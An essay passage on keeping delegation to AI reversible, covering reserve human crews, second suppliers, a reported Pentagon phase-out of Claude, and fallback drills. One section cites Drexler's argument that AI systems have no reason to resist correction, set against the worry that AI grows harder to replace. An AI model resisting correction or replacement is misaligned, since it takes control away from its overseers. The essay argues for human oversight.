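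At $150,000 a person, the crew costs $9 million a year. Suppose the company has a million customers and a 1% chance each year of having to switch off suddenly. With the second supplier but no crew, customers would lose power for 18 days. If each day without power costs a customer $100, customers' combined expected loss is $18 million a year, and the crew is worth its cost if it prevents more than half of that loss. But if the company loses only $5 in sales per customer per day, its own expected loss is $0.9 million a year, a tenth of the crew's cost. It would probably hire the crew only if a regulator required it or customers could claim compensation.

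### The Pentagon's withdrawal from Claude

In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using Anthropic's products after a six-month phase-out. The company had refused to drop contract terms restricting the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its model Claude was the first the military had approved for classified networks, and other companies had built it into their own military software.

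Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that many users resisted the order to stop using Claude. Some delayed because they were still building automated tasks with it, and one agency's information chief planned to move slowly, hoping for a settlement. Developers would lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data, and some staff went back to querying data by hand in Excel. The users who had to carry out the order therefore had an immediate interest in keeping Claude.

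The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping one model for another would take minutes, but retraining the people who relied on the old one would take much longer.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official as saying that about 90% of the classified work had moved by September. Anthropic was still challenging the ban in court, but an appeals court ruled for the government later that month, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The withdrawal took about seven months,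 a little longer than Hegseth had ordered but much less than the contractor had feared.

This is good evidence that even a deeply embedded AI service can be replaced when a powerful customer insists, but much weaker evidence that people can take work back from AI, because most of the work went to other companies' models. The Pentagon could also keep using Claude during the move, so it never had to find out how long it could last without AI.

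### How AI could help people take control back

AI might also make delegation easier to undo, for example by teaching people skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied six doctors and found that training with AI improved the quality of their later colonoscopies. Six doctors are too few to settle the matter, but the result is a reason to doubt that learning with AI always leaves people less capable.

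If an AI tutor cut the power company's retraining from 18 months to six, the company would need a year less warning. It would still need almost six months, and it would have to start the training before an emergency or use a tutor that didn't depend on the system the company was switching off.

AI services could also document the systems they run by writing manuals, explaining each change they make, and running simulations to find out which settings matter. Fogbank's makers did not know that its impurity mattered, so they would have left it out of a manual, but a simulation might have revealed its importance. The company would still have to check that people could run the plant from the manual.

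In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler expects AI to speed up every stage of designing, building and adapting complex systems. Where an old process is hard to repair, AI could replace the whole process or bypass the organisation that runs it. He also argues that AI systems have no reason to resist correction when "plans include plans for revising plans".

This is a serious answer to Hendrycks and colleagues, who assume that AI gets harder to replace as societies rely on it more. If AI cut the time to install a second system from 21 days to three, the power company could change suppliers without a reserve crew. But a plan for revision needs resources, because a contract can require a review every two years without keeping any operator's skills current.

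A replacement built by AI also leaves people dependent on AI. That dependence hardly matters if the problem is one faulty supplier, but it is serious if people no longer understand their institutions well enough to steer them, because they then need to regain that understanding as well as get a better system.

### Fallback measures and their costs

Regular practice without AI is the simplest way to maintain skills, but it can harm the people the AI would have helped. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. At those rates, a hospital that did one in ten colonoscopies without AI to keep its doctors in practice would miss adenomas in about 1.4 more patients per 100. The harm could be much smaller with experienced doctors, since AI made no significant difference to those in the Norwegian trial.

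Practice alone may not be enough, either. After the Polish centres introduced AI, doctors still did nearly half of the colonoscopies without it (648 of 1,382). If the AI did cause the fall in detection, this much ordinary practice did not prevent it. Sánchez proposes auditing how well clinicians perform without AI, which would at least reveal a decline, though nobody has yet tested whether such audits make patients safer. Simulators let people practise without risk, but they cost money and can prepare people only for the emergencies their designers thought of.

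Spare human capacity has already helped restore a power grid. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies still had manual switches and workers who knew how to use them, so crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. When hackers disabled computers at the Norwegian aluminium maker Norsk Hydro in 2019, some former employees came out of retirement to help run plants manually. A reserve of retired workers costs little, but it disappears within a generation unless younger people learn the same skills.

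A second supplier protects a customer against one company's failure, price rises or refusal to cooperate. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the move from Claude, called relying on a single model a mistake. Customers have to pay for the extra contract, keep their data in a form both systems can use, and test the second system often enough to know it works. Suppliers also lose influence when customers can easily replace them. Anthropic had tried to limit military uses of its AI, and the Pentagon moved to suppliers that would accept the department's terms. Customers may use this greater control to remove safeguards that protect other people.

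If delegated control has an expiry date, those who want it to continue must get it renewed. The US Congress set such dates for several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. It renewed them repeatedly, but the 2015 deadline helped reformers end the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and three of the powers lapsed in 2020. Each deadline takes up lawmakers' time, and uncertainty about renewal can discourage companies from investing.

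An expiry date also does little if letting the authority lapse would do too much harm. A regulator could give the power company's AI services permission to run the grid for five years at a time, but if there were no reserve crew or second supplier, it would have to renew the permission every time. The regulator could instead make renewal depend on a drill in which the company switches off its AI services for two days, one day less than it should be able to manage without them. The drill would cost money and might cause some local power cuts, but it would show the regulator whether the company could still run the grid without AI and leave time to require repairs if it couldn't.
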